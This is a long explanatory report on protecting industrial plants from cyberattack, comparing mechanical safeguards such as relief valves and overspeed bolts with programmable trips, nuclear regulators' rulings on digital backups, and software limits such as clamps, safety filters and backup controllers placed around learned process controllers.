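There is also a point at which better hardware stops helping. If $a$ is the probability that a direct attack on the SIS succeeds, and nobody can get in through the control system, their formula limits the SIS's probability of physical failure to

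$$P \le \frac{1 - 149a}{117(1 - a)}$$

With no attacks on the SIS, this gives 1/117. As $a$ approaches 1/149, or about 0.7%, the permitted probability falls to zero, and beyond that no SIS is reliable enough. The owner would then have to secure the SIS better or reduce the risk another way, such as with a device the attacker can't reach.

But the inputs are hard to estimate. Tantawy and colleagues based their probabilities on their own penetration tests and a US database of software flaws, and present them only as illustrations. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack. Probably nobody knows the odds of a successful attack to a tenth of a percentage point either, yet they found that raising $a$ by that much (0.001) changes the required risk reduction by about 15% when the probabilities are small, and by around 80% close to the limit.

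In Idaho National Laboratory's *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) agree that analysts can't treat attacks probabilistically, and tell them to consider whether an attack is feasible instead of estimating its likelihood. They would keep failure probabilities only for safeguards that an attacker can't reach digitally. They would give any other safeguard "no or low credit", because its record comes from years in which nobody was trying to disable it.

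This is a good answer for deciding what to protect, because the relief valve stops 99 overpressure attacks in 100 whether they come every year or once in a thousand years. *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* (Lampe, 2024) describes the aim as controlling impact independently of likelihood. But an owner deciding how much to spend still needs some view of how likely an attack is. The rule is also blunt, because "low credit" has no number attached and does little to help an analyst distinguish a carefully isolated SIS from one that shares the office network.

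### What counts as an engineered control

Lampe and Gold describe three archetypes for engineered controls. Direct replacement substitutes a physical mechanism for the digital logic in a control loop. Redundancy combines a physical mechanism with the digital one. In Marszal's analog copy, for example, the shut-off valve stays open only while both the SIS and the relay allow it. Boundary mechanisms, such as relief valves and overspeed bolts, act at a physical threshold beyond the limits in the software, and the digital controls still run the plant below that threshold.

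Some designs keep the software but move its settings out of remote reach. Lampe and Gold give the example of a motor's variable-frequency drive. Many newer drives need a software tool for configuration, but an engineer could choose one with small physical switches on the drive itself. Someone would then have to stand at the drive to change those settings. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that this isn't foolproof, and that engineered controls scale poorly because engineers often design them for one particular situation.

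Idaho National Laboratory has published examples of good designs in its *Engineering Controls Database* to make them easier to reuse. Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* lists six families of controls: restrict, recognize, resist, redirect, restore and reconfigure. They range from removing a route of attack to monitoring for trouble, speeding up recovery and adapting afterwards.

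A plant could have many engineered controls in this sense and still rely entirely on protection that software can defeat. The report that accompanies the database, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, says that the controls act at "physical and algorithmic levels". Lampe and Gold, for instance, count control logic that tolerates false inputs as an engineered control. Such logic can help against a forged sensor reading, but they note that it remains open to attacks on the logic itself, such as a supply-chain compromise.

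*Mechanical Protection Layers* (2020) is entry M0805 in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques and the defences against them. It recommends physical or mechanical devices, such as interlocks, rupture discs and relief valves, to protect against property damage and loss of safety. The entry gives security staff a recognised reference for protection that their usual tools don't cover. But it specifies "minimal digital components" rather than none, and many interlocks today are code in a programmable logic controller (PLC).

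### A rupture disc in a simulated reactor

The Kenexis check can mark only scenarios recorded in a hazard study. Wright and colleagues point out that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent failures, because they would rarely happen by chance. But an attacker can send two commands almost as easily as one. A relief valve large enough for either a blocked outlet or a heater stuck at full power may be too small for both at once.

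Nobody could check all these combinations by hand. Hahn (2026) calculates in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis* that there are more than 75 million ways to choose five items from a hundred. Hahn and others at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, are developing software called ARCADE to search for dangerous sequences automatically. It sends harmful commands to a model of the plant, without simulating the break-in, and records whether any measurement passes a safe limit. A pilot described in *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* (Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of commands on a simulated nuclear plant in about 48 hours, using a small server.

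The simulated plant, Asherah, comes from the University of São Paulo and models a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. A relief valve on the pressuriser, the tank that maintains this pressure, releases any excess. Unlike a simple spring valve, it responds to commands, so an attacker can open it when nothing is wrong and make the reactor lose pressure.

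Hahn's team put a rupture disc in line with the valve. Opening the valve now releases nothing unless the pressure is high enough to burst the disc. When they simulated the attack again, the single command that had caused harm no longer did. Hahn calls the change inexpensive but warns that it may not meet the plant's operational requirements.

With the disc in place, operators could no longer lower the pressure on purpose by opening the valve, unless the disc had already burst. The disc also protects only once, so an attacker who first drove the pressure up until it burst could then hold the valve open. The reported success covers only an attack with one command.

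Asherah is a rough guide to real plants. It isn't a qualified plant simulator or an exact copy of any existing reactor, and it leaves out some controllers and alarms. The pilot tried only commands that the plant did not need. It did not test what happens when an attacker blocks, mistimes or cuts short a necessary command. As of May 2026, the team had not validated the search method. Still, the simulation let the engineers find a relief valve that an attacker could misuse, then change the design and test the result before anyone bought a part.

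### What "unhackable" leaves out

Kenexis contends that designers can make any process plant inherently safe against cyberattack. In a slide in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, Marszal states that well-designed plants don't need cybersecurity to prevent a catastrophic loss of containment. The company's favourite evidence is the distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling. There are dozens of ways to overpressure one, but Kenexis says this almost never happens, and credits relief valves that can vent the gas from any conceivable cause. Kenexis gives no accident figures. A good safety record is also better evidence about single faults than about an attacker who causes several at once.

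No virus can change the spring in a relief valve, but someone at the site can overtighten it or close a hand valve beneath the relief valve. CCE assumes an attacker with physical access, so relief valves aren't immune to attack. However, the attacker must go to each valve in person, which makes it much harder to attack a hundred vessels at once.

A valve can also have the wrong setting. The technician who adjusts the spring works from a set pressure that is probably stored in a maintenance database. An attacker who changed it from 110 to 130 bar might get the technician to disable the protection, though not until the next service. An honest mistake in the same record would do equal damage. A valve that was big enough when the plant opened may also be too small after an expansion, which is why Lampe wants engineers to keep checking that their controls still work as the system changes.

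Attackers can also get in through the supply chain. Wright and colleagues compared six established methods of hazard analysis with the twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering (CIE) and found that none of the six addressed supply-chain security. A replacement part may have the same function as the old one but contain a microprocessor. Lampe notes that the relays protecting power grids are increasingly digital. Marszal's list of safeguards that are safe from cyberattack includes "motor monitoring devices", which could mean either a metal strip that bends as it heats up or a small computer with a network port. A team that marks safeguards from a list of types could easily get this wrong, so someone has to inspect the installed part.

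## The case for programmable protection

Most microprocessors in protective devices are there because an owner wanted them. Specialists in functional safety, the discipline behind safety integrity levels (SILs), have spent decades replacing springs and relays with electronics, mainly to detect a broken trip before it is needed. Most of their other reasons also have nothing to do with attackers.

### Self-tests and voting

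A programmable trip can check its own circuits continually and raise an alarm when one fails, whereas a seized spring gives no warning. The device described earlier has one hidden fault per hundred years, a yearly proof test and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005. If self-tests catch nine in ten of these faults and a technician repairs each within a day, only the remaining tenth stay hidden until the yearly test, and the PFD falls to about 0.0005.

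Engineers also install three channels, each with its own sensor and processor, and let any two of them trip the machine. If each channel fails to respond with probability $p$, the trip as a whole fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p$ at 0.01, this comes to about 0.0003, more than thirty times better than a single channel. Voting also prevents spurious trips, because one channel that wrongly signals danger can't stop the plant alone. Relays can vote too, but a computer can compare the three readings and identify a channel that has started to drift.

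Some limits have to be calculated from several measurements, which relays do badly. For example, how close a reactor's fuel is to overheating depends on power, pressure, temperature and coolant flow. If relays use a fixed threshold for each measurement, each threshold has to allow for the worst values of the other three. A computer can calculate the actual margin, which lets the reactor run closer to the limit.

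The voting formula assumes that the channels fail independently. If 5% of each channel's failures also disable the other two, the PFD rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0008. If every channel runs the same program, a mistake in it can disable them all at once, however many there are.

### Replacing the overspeed bolt

*Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006) makes a detailed case for retiring the mechanical bolt that trips a turbine when it spins too fast. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies and published the report, found that the bolt's trip speed on an 1,800 rpm turbine can be off by up to 50 rpm either way as the spring changes and dirt adds friction. An industry standard calls for electronic speed sensors to be accurate within 1% of the trip speed, or about 20 rpm on the same machine.

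Testing the bolt is a bigger problem. Operators usually disconnect the generator, disable the electronic trip, and run the turbine above its normal speed until the bolt moves. If it doesn't move, the only protection left is an operator at a manual switch. EPRI cites an insurers' estimate that half of all catastrophic overspeeds at power plants happened during failed tests. Since turbines spend very little time under test, an hour of testing must be far more dangerous than an hour of ordinary running.

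That estimate, which EPRI took from a 1999 magazine article, is evidence against the test more than against the bolt. Taylor and Smith, two control engineers, describe gentler tests in *Turbine Overspeed Systems and Required Response Times* (2009). On some machines, a technician can inject oil behind the bolt and work out the trip speed from the oil pressure. Others have two bolts, so one can protect the turbine while a technician tests the other. Taylor and Smith still prefer electronics, mainly because bolts stick. They also know of a wrongly assembled bolt that struck its lever in the wrong place, although the system seemed to work for years.

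In the electronic version, probes count the passing teeth of a wheel on the shaft. A technician can test one channel at a time while the turbine keeps generating, by feeding the channel a simulated overspeed signal and checking that it votes to trip. The owner still has to test the steam valves, which EPRI considers the least reliable part of either system, but can do so without overspeeding the turbine.

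The two large insurers that EPRI's team consulted preferred electronic protection, and all three turbine makers had stopped fitting bolts to new machines. The insurers' opinion is better evidence because they pay for wrecked turbines, while the makers sell the electronic replacement.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes two standards that cover these devices. According to Taylor and Smith, API 612, for special-purpose steam turbines, requires three independent measuring circuits and two-out-of-three voting. API 670, for machinery protection, allows 40 milliseconds to detect an overspeed and switch the output, and includes a warning that some machines need a faster response. By 2009 both standards dealt only with electronic detection.

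Electronic systems can also measure how long their own shutdowns take. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that the fifth edition of API 670 added requirements for the overspeed system's response time, and that newer devices raise an alarm when a shutdown takes too long. In one of Taylor and Smith's tests, a small diode that suppresses electrical noise slowed a trip valve's response from 140 to 220 milliseconds, a delay too short to notice by eye. Engineers often add these diodes when they replace mechanical controls, so converting to electronics can cause the delay.

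The drawback of programmable protection is that the trip speed is now a number in memory. The device also stores the number of teeth on the wheel, which it uses to convert pulses into speed. If someone changed the tooth count from 60 to 66, the device would read 3,600 rpm when the turbine was turning at 3,960, and a trip set at 3,960 would not act.

EPRI considered human error the most likely cause of catastrophe where users can change the trip speed. It wanted the device to block changes from any connected remote system, but left each owner to decide how strong the cybersecurity should be. API 670 requires more separation. Istec's *What does the API Standard 670 state about overspeed detection systems?* summarises the standard as requiring that the overspeed system do nothing else and share no components with other protection or monitoring. But customers also like integration, and Emerson's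 product data sheet *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection* advertises a full connection to the plant's distributed control system (DCS). That connection is harmless if it only carries readings out, so the owner has to check that nobody can send a new trip speed back through it.

### Shutting off pressure instead of venting it

At a large plant, relief valves usually send gas to a flare. One event, such as a loss of cooling water, can make many vessels vent at once. Designers traditionally sized flares for that worst case and gave no credit to trips that might prevent it, according to *Using Instrumented Systems for Overpressure Protection*. But many communities no longer accept flaring on that scale, and large flares have become more expensive.

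A high-integrity pressure protection system (HIPPS) is a safety instrumented system (SIS) that does a relief valve's job by closing fast valves to cut off the source of pressure. E2G, an engineering consultancy, points out that a HIPPS can make a large flare unnecessary.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) pressure vessel code permits the use of instruments in place of relief valves. Inspectioneering's *ASME Pressure Vessels Without PRDs* (2023) traces the permission to paragraph UG-140 of Section VIII, most of which has since moved to Section XIII, Part 13. Long before the code covered it, companies were using instruments this way in cases where the fluid would foul or plug a relief valve, or where a vessel would have needed an unreasonable number of valves. One condition, E2G notes, is that the user must justify the system with a risk analysis.

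Fouling is a strong reason to prefer instruments, because a plugged relief valve gives no protection. Using instruments to save money on a smaller flare is riskier, since it can make the remaining relief valves depend on software. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten distillation columns share a flare big enough for two of them, and that each column has a HIPPS with a PFD of 0.01. If the ten systems fail independently, a loss of cooling overloads the flare only when three or more fail together, about once in 9,000 cooling losses. An attacker who disables all ten and then stops the cooling water overloads it every time. The relief valves still open, but pressure backing up in the flare pipe may keep them from venting fast enough, a problem that inspecting the valves alone would not reveal.

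### Devices that report and devices that accept changes

Adding a network connection to a protective device does not always weaken it. Some plants fit relief valves with sensors that detect the sound of escaping gas or the movement of the valve stem. Operators then learn quickly that a valve has opened or is leaking, which they might otherwise discover only at the next inspection. An attacker who controls the sensor can hide a release, or fake one and perhaps provoke an operator into a bad decision, but the spring still opens the valve at the same pressure.

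Circuit breakers are harder to judge. In an older breaker, an overload heats a metal strip until it bends and releases the contacts, and a short circuit releases them faster through an electromagnet. A digital trip unit measures the current and calculates when to open the breaker. Engineers can tune it so that the breaker nearest a fault opens first and the rest of the plant keeps its power, and they can look up the fault current afterwards. On some units, a technician sets the limits with dials on the front, and the network port only sends out readings. Others accept new limits over the network, so an attacker could raise the trip current high enough for an overload to burn a cable.

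Owners may not know which kind of protection they have. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), supported by the nuclear regulators of China, Finland, France, Sweden and the UK, describes small digital devices in breakers, diesel generators and cooling systems, which had not used them before. When the EPR projects began, the regulators had few or no rules for assessing such devices.

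A valve positioner adjusts the air pressure on a valve until its opening matches the controller's command. Smart positioners also record friction and travel, which can show that a valve is beginning to stick. Some can test a shut-off valve while the plant runs by moving it a short way and back. EPRI noted that these partial tests can find a stuck valve but not a leaking one, and warned that the test equipment must never be able to stop the valve from closing fully.

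A smart positioner stores its calibration in memory, so an attacker who rewrote it could leave a valve 10% open while the positioner indicated that it was shut. A designer can protect a trip from this by putting a separate solenoid valve between the positioner and the actuator. When the trip circuit loses power, the solenoid valve releases the air and a spring closes the main valve, whatever the positioner is doing. The plant still has the positioner's friction records.

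### Why nuclear regulators wanted a different kind of backup

EPRI found that one nuclear insurer gave owners credit for a backup overspeed trip even when it was part of the same double or triple electronic system. UK nuclear regulators were much less willing to accept a similar argument for a reactor.

The dispute concerned the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva wanted to build in Britain. HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), a letter from the safety regulator of the time, warned them that the control systems could prevent approval of the design. A computer system called Teleperm XS would shut the reactor down in an emergency, and a second computer system, SPPA-T2000, would back it up. HSE compared the companies' reliability figures with those for Sizewell B, a British reactor from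 the 1990s whose backup uses magnetic logic hardware:

| Reactor | PFD of main computer system | Type of backup | PFD of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR, as first proposed | 0.00001 | Computer, PFD 0.0001 | 0.000000001 |
| Sizewell B | 0.0001 | Hardware | 0.0000001 for the most frequent faults |

The EPR's combined figure is the product of the two PFDs, so it assumes that the systems never fail for the same reason. HSE doubted this because the same company had originally developed both systems and they exchanged a lot of data. It also noted that nuclear standards normally allow no claim below 0.0001 for a computer-based system.

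Testing could not have settled the matter. To show with 95% confidence that a PFD is below $p$, an engineer needs about $3/p$ demands without a failure. A PFD of 0.0001 therefore requires 30,000 demands, which is feasible in simulation, but the pair would require three billion.

HSE also objected that less critical systems could write to the protection system, whereas usual UK practice allowed messages only in the other direction. This objection was the most relevant to cyberattack, because each such link is a possible route into the protection system.

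In the letter, HSE told the companies to review whether a non-computerised hardware backup was reasonably practicable, but did not order them to add one. Under British law, a safety measure is normally reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE gave no cost estimate, but it pointed out that the design of Olkiluoto 3, the EPR then under construction in Finland, already included such a backup, which made it difficult to argue that one was impracticable.

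In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators said jointly that the EPR's original design did not keep control and safety systems independent, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009). EDF and Areva agreed to a non-computerised safety system for the UK, one-way communication out of the protection system and lower reliability claims for the computers. HSE closed the issue in November 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*. Building had not begun in Britain, but construction was well advanced in Finland and France, where World Nuclear News noted that redesign was harder.

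Eleven years later, the regulators' joint statement was more cautious about backups. MDEP accepted that backups can add protection if they don't make the overall system too complex. But experience with safety systems showed that shared faults came mainly from mistakes in maintenance and calibration, and secondarily from design. An extra system gives technicians more to maintain and calibrate, so it doesn't necessarily make a plant safer. The regulators had also found no significant design problems in Teleperm XS. This is probably the best argument against a mandatory hardwired backup, though it concerns honest mistakes and leaves open whether a second system is worth maintaining when someone is deliberately disabling the first.

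### The American rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never required hardwired protection. Under its 1993 policy, a reactor owner had to consider what would happen if one fault disabled all the identical channels of a digital system. If that could defeat a safety function, the owner needed a different means of performing that function, or a different function that would be adequate. The backup could be a second computer if the same fault was unlikely to affect it.

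In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, Dorman (2022), the agency's executive director, asked the commissioners to relax this requirement, arguing that digital design and risk analysis had matured. Under the proposal, owners could do without a second automatic system if they showed that the shared fault added little risk or that other measures dealt with it. The industry stood to save the cost of designing, qualifying and maintaining equipment that might add little safety.

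The NRC's commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023. The new policy, set out in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023), still requires a diverse backup for a fault that would add significant risk, unless the owner proves that other measures are adequate. The NRC added the policy to its guidance for reviewers in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

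Dorman limited the new freedom. Owners must assume a pessimistic value for how often digital channels fail together, because the industry had too little experience to estimate it. For the most safety-significant equipment, they can't get approval by arguing that good design has made such failures rarer.

The staff also wanted to keep a firm requirement for separate controls in the main control room, so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand after a digital failure. The staff refused a request from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, to base this requirement on risk analysis too. But the commissioners' final text lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe. It also leaves in force the 1993 ruling that these controls need not be hardwired.

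The NRC's policy addresses design mistakes. Two computers with different processors and programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but an attacker who can reach both may be able to disable each in a different way. An owner could therefore comply fully with the policy and still rely entirely on protection that software can command.

### Logic that nobody can rewrite in service

Some designers keep electronic logic but make it impossible to reprogram. The non-computerised system for the UK EPR, described in EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, uses the UNICORN platform. Another choice is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers configure as a fixed set of circuits. It can compare speeds and count votes without running a program.

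Configuring an antifuse FPGA makes permanent connections in the chip, so nobody can load a different design later. Other types of FPGA hold their configuration in memory, and anyone who reaches the programming port can replace it. Even permanent logic offers little protection if it reads its trip limit from a memory that a message can change.

Fixed logic is expensive to improve, because an engineer who finds a mistake has to replace chips or circuit boards. Fixed logic may also be hard to check. In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) observe that a person can work out what a relay panel does by following its wires, while modern digital equipment has so many layers that people can rarely understand all of them. A complex FPGA is more like a computer than a relay panel in this respect. EPRI reports that the NRC expects developers of complex programmable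 logic to follow a process comparable to the one for software.

Owners of ordinary safety controllers can get part of the benefit more cheaply by disconnecting them from the control network. StJohn-Green and Wetherill note that, after the Triton attack on a safety controller, at least one vendor advised customers not to leave such systems permanently connected. Owners who disconnect them lose some live monitoring, and a technician's maintenance laptop can still carry an attack.

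### Evidence that would favour one side

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found that 43 of 1,580 reports of safety-significant events at US reactors from 2016 to 2023 involved digital equipment, and 20 of those were related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6% of the total. The digital share of all reports rose from 1.37% to 5.56% over the period, but that could simply be because owners had installed more digital equipment.

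Shared failures do occur. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier review that identified 97 digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015. Of these events, 18 were confirmed or potential common-cause failures. The databases do not consistently record how many devices were in service, for how long, or how often the plant needed them. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a PFD to compare with that of a bolt or a relay.

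The most useful evidence on accidents would be a count of demands and failures for digital and mechanical trips on similar machines, including failures that disabled every channel. If digital trips still failed less often, the case for removing the mechanical ones would be strong. For hardwired backups, regulators would need to compare how often a backup acted when the computers had failed with how often it caused maintenance errors or spurious trips. At a reactor, even a few successful backup actions could outweigh those problems, because one failure to shut down might be catastrophic.

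These records would provide little evidence about attacks, but an owner can test for those directly. During an outage, a test team could take control of every computer and network connection that reaches the overspeed trip and try to change its limit or block its output. The owner would have good reason to replace the bolt with a trip that withstood every attempt, since it would also have self-tests and voting. If the team succeeded, the owner would need something else to stop an attacker.

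## The case for learned controllers kept inside software limits

Companies that install learned controllers usually leave a plant's trips and relief valves in place. The controller chooses the setpoints or valve positions that fixed rules or an operator chose before. Staff at a Japanese chemical plant said they had no worries about AI running the equipment, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal control. Their account appears in *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied their controller. Developers add that, with good software limits, the plant should rarely need its trips.

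### Cooling at Google and in commercial buildings

Google reported in 2016 that it had used machine learning to cut the energy for cooling its data centres by up to 40%. The 2018 version, which controlled the cooling directly, took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose the best. Gamble and Gao reported that efficiency gains grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the controller with past performance, so they may include the effects of other changes. Google had restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

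*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may have been predictive control. In predictive control, software uses a model of the plant to plan a few steps ahead. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits this method with a well-documented 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres. Some of the gains may therefore not require a learned policy.

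*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial with a fairer comparison, which DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Every five minutes, the learned controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was higher when the plant used less energy.

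The learned controller and Trane's rule-based program ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other building. The developers measured these savings themselves, but they had tuned the rule-based program beforehand. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was near capacity and the controller had fewer useful choices.

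### Valves at a chemical plant

Yokogawa's controller had more direct authority. At Yokkaichi in Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Weather changes disturbed the column so much that conventional automation could not control two of its valves, and operators adjusted them by hand.

Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then JSR, built a simulation from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it. They checked the controller's behaviour against past operating records, including records of problems. Operators entered its suggested valve positions by hand before the companies let it move the valves itself. According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 with the existing interlocks in place. Some operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because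 it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. This vendor figure compares automatic with manual control, so it is weak evidence of how much a learned controller would improve on a good automatic one.

Yokogawa also reported that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But the company later described a new version starting up after a shutdown in spring 2022, so it is hard to judge how well the original worked after the plant changed. Yokogawa observed no problems in almost a year of testing. This is weak evidence about rare accidents, because a year without a serious failure only rules out, at 95% confidence, rates above three a year.

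### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Learned control has since spread to larger sites. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a liquid called amine removes acid gases from natural gas. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says that the company has extended reinforcement learning from a pilot to its air-cooled data centres. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, describes a similar system at several sites run by Equinix, a data-centre company. The companies themselves reported all of these savings:

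| Site | What the controller adjusts | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power (initial results) |
| Meta pilot data centre | Air cooling | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water |
| Equinix, Frankfurt | Temperature and humidity of the airflow | 900 MWh a year |

The Frankfurt saving is equivalent to switching off a load of about 100 kilowatts all year.

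Imubit sells oil refineries a learned controller that sends new targets to a plant's existing control system every minute, within limits set by the plant's engineers. At one refinery, operators had kept a buffer between their diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, and the specification. A live estimate of the flash point let them narrow the buffer and make more diesel. Imubit had more than 90 applications controlling equipment in industrial plants by September 2024, according to its announcement, *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2024).

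On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa made learned control a standard function of CENTUM, its main distributed control system (DCS). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the function runs in the same field controller as the ordinary control loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, which means many owners could eventually adopt learned control as a software feature.

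The savings are probably real at many of these sites, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may not predict what another site would save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed. There is less evidence on safety. Luo and colleagues found that their controller stayed within its limits about as often as the rule-based program. The companies' accounts of the other deployments report savings but not how often the plant needed a trip before and after the change.

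### Clamps

A clamp is the simplest software limit. Suppose a learned controller chooses the pressure setpoint for the example vessel, which normally runs at 80 bar and has a safety instrumented system (SIS) that trips at 100. The engineers allow the controller to choose between 75 and 85 bar and to move by at most 1 bar a minute. If the policy's output is $a$ and the present setpoint is $s$, the clamp sends the pressure loop

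$$s_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\max(a,\ 75,\ s-1),\ 85,\ s+1\big)$$

If the setpoint is 80 bar and the policy outputs 95, the loop receives 81. Even if the policy keeps outputting 95, the setpoint stops rising at 85.

A clamp needs no model of the plant and works however badly the policy was trained. But its code must be uncompromised, because an attacker who can raise the limit from 85 to 120 bar has effectively removed it. A clamp also restricts only the command, so if the outlet valve sticks shut, the pressure can pass 100 bar with the setpoint still at 80. Separate clamps can miss dangerous combinations, such as a heater at its permitted maximum while the coolant is at its permitted minimum. A rate limit also slows moves away from danger, unless the engineers allow faster moves in the safe direction.

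Luo and colleagues set 59 limits on the controller's actions. The software could guarantee that the controller stayed within them because it checked every possible action against them before sending one. Choosing the limits was harder, because the building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one but had never had to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action.

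### Safety filters

A safety filter limits what happens to the plant as well as what the controller can command. It predicts the result of the controller's chosen action, lets the action through unchanged if the result is safe, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe action.

Suppose that a learned controller moves the vessel's outlet valve directly, and that the filter has to keep the pressure at or below 90 bar. If the valve is $v$ percent open, the filter's model predicts the pressure one minute later as

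$$p_{\text{next}} = p + 6 - 0.1v$$

The compressor adds 6 bar a minute, and the valve releases more gas the further it opens. The pressure is now 88 bar and the valve is 40% open. The policy's next action would close the valve to 30% and raise the pressure to 91 bar. Leaving the valve at 40% would bring it to exactly 90 bar, so 40% looks like the nearest safe action.

But the valve can move by only 10 percentage points a minute. From 40% it could reach only 50% in the following minute, and the pressure would still rise to 91 bar. The filter therefore has to look further ahead and choose an action that leaves a safe next action available. In this example it opens the valve to 45% now, 55% a minute later and 65% a minute after that, and the pressure peaks at exactly 90 bar.

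This result depends on an accurate model. If the compressor actually adds 7 bar a minute, the same sequence takes the pressure to 92.5 bar. Designers can allow for such errors by lowering the filter's target pressure, but this reduces the plant's operating range.

Luo and colleagues used a related method. Their software generated about 100,000 permitted actions at each step, and ten neural networks predicted the effects of each. It discarded an action unless

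$$\mu + \sigma \le \text{limit}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, an action passes if $\sigma$ is 0.5°F and fails if it is 1°F. The software usually chose the surviving action with the best predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. In this way it enforced 24 limits on measurements such as temperatures, but only if the predictions were right. Luo and colleagues considered a firm guarantee impossible.

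Ten networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. Early versions often ignored the proposed action when predicting its effect, because the old rule-based program had kept many settings constant and the data showed little of what happened when they changed. A filter using such a model would treat dangerous and harmless actions alike. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests that changed one action at a time and checked whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.

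The filter also needs accurate sensors. At one site, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where a 45°F limit applied. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to 45°F and saved energy. That was safe if the supply thermometer was correct. If it was reading 2°F low, the water was at 47°F, and the software had no sign that anything was wrong.

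### Backup controllers

The third kind of limit consists of a monitor and a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The learned controller runs the plant until the monitor detects trouble, and then the simple controller takes over. The engineers don't have to understand the learned controller, but they must show that the monitor will always switch early enough for the simple one to recover.

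In the vessel, the backup might open the outlet valve by 10 percentage points a minute until the pressure stops rising. If the valve is already 40% open, the backup can keep the pressure at or below 90 bar by taking over at 89 bar. If the learned controller has closed the valve to 20%, the backup needs to take over by 84 bar, so a monitor that watched only the pressure and switched at 89 bar would be too late. The monitor and the backup also need true readings, working valves and code that an attacker has not altered.

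In the trial by Luo and colleagues, the plant returned to Trane's rule-based program if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. An operator then had to flip a switch to restore AI control. Waiting for a limit to be exceeded is reasonable when the result is a slightly warm building, but on a pressure vessel the monitor would have to act sooner.

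The backup must also be able to do the job. At Yokkaichi, ordinary automation had never managed the two valves, so if the AI is stopped, operators must adjust them by hand again. The backup therefore depends on operators keeping a skill they now seldom use.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partner agencies warn about this loss of skill in their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control. They advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant stops using AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise owners to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail.

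The agencies' firmest statement is that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. The second reason mainly concerns language models, but the first could apply equally to a small learned policy that moves a valve. Neither rules out a learned controller that optimises production while a separate safety instrumented system handles emergencies.

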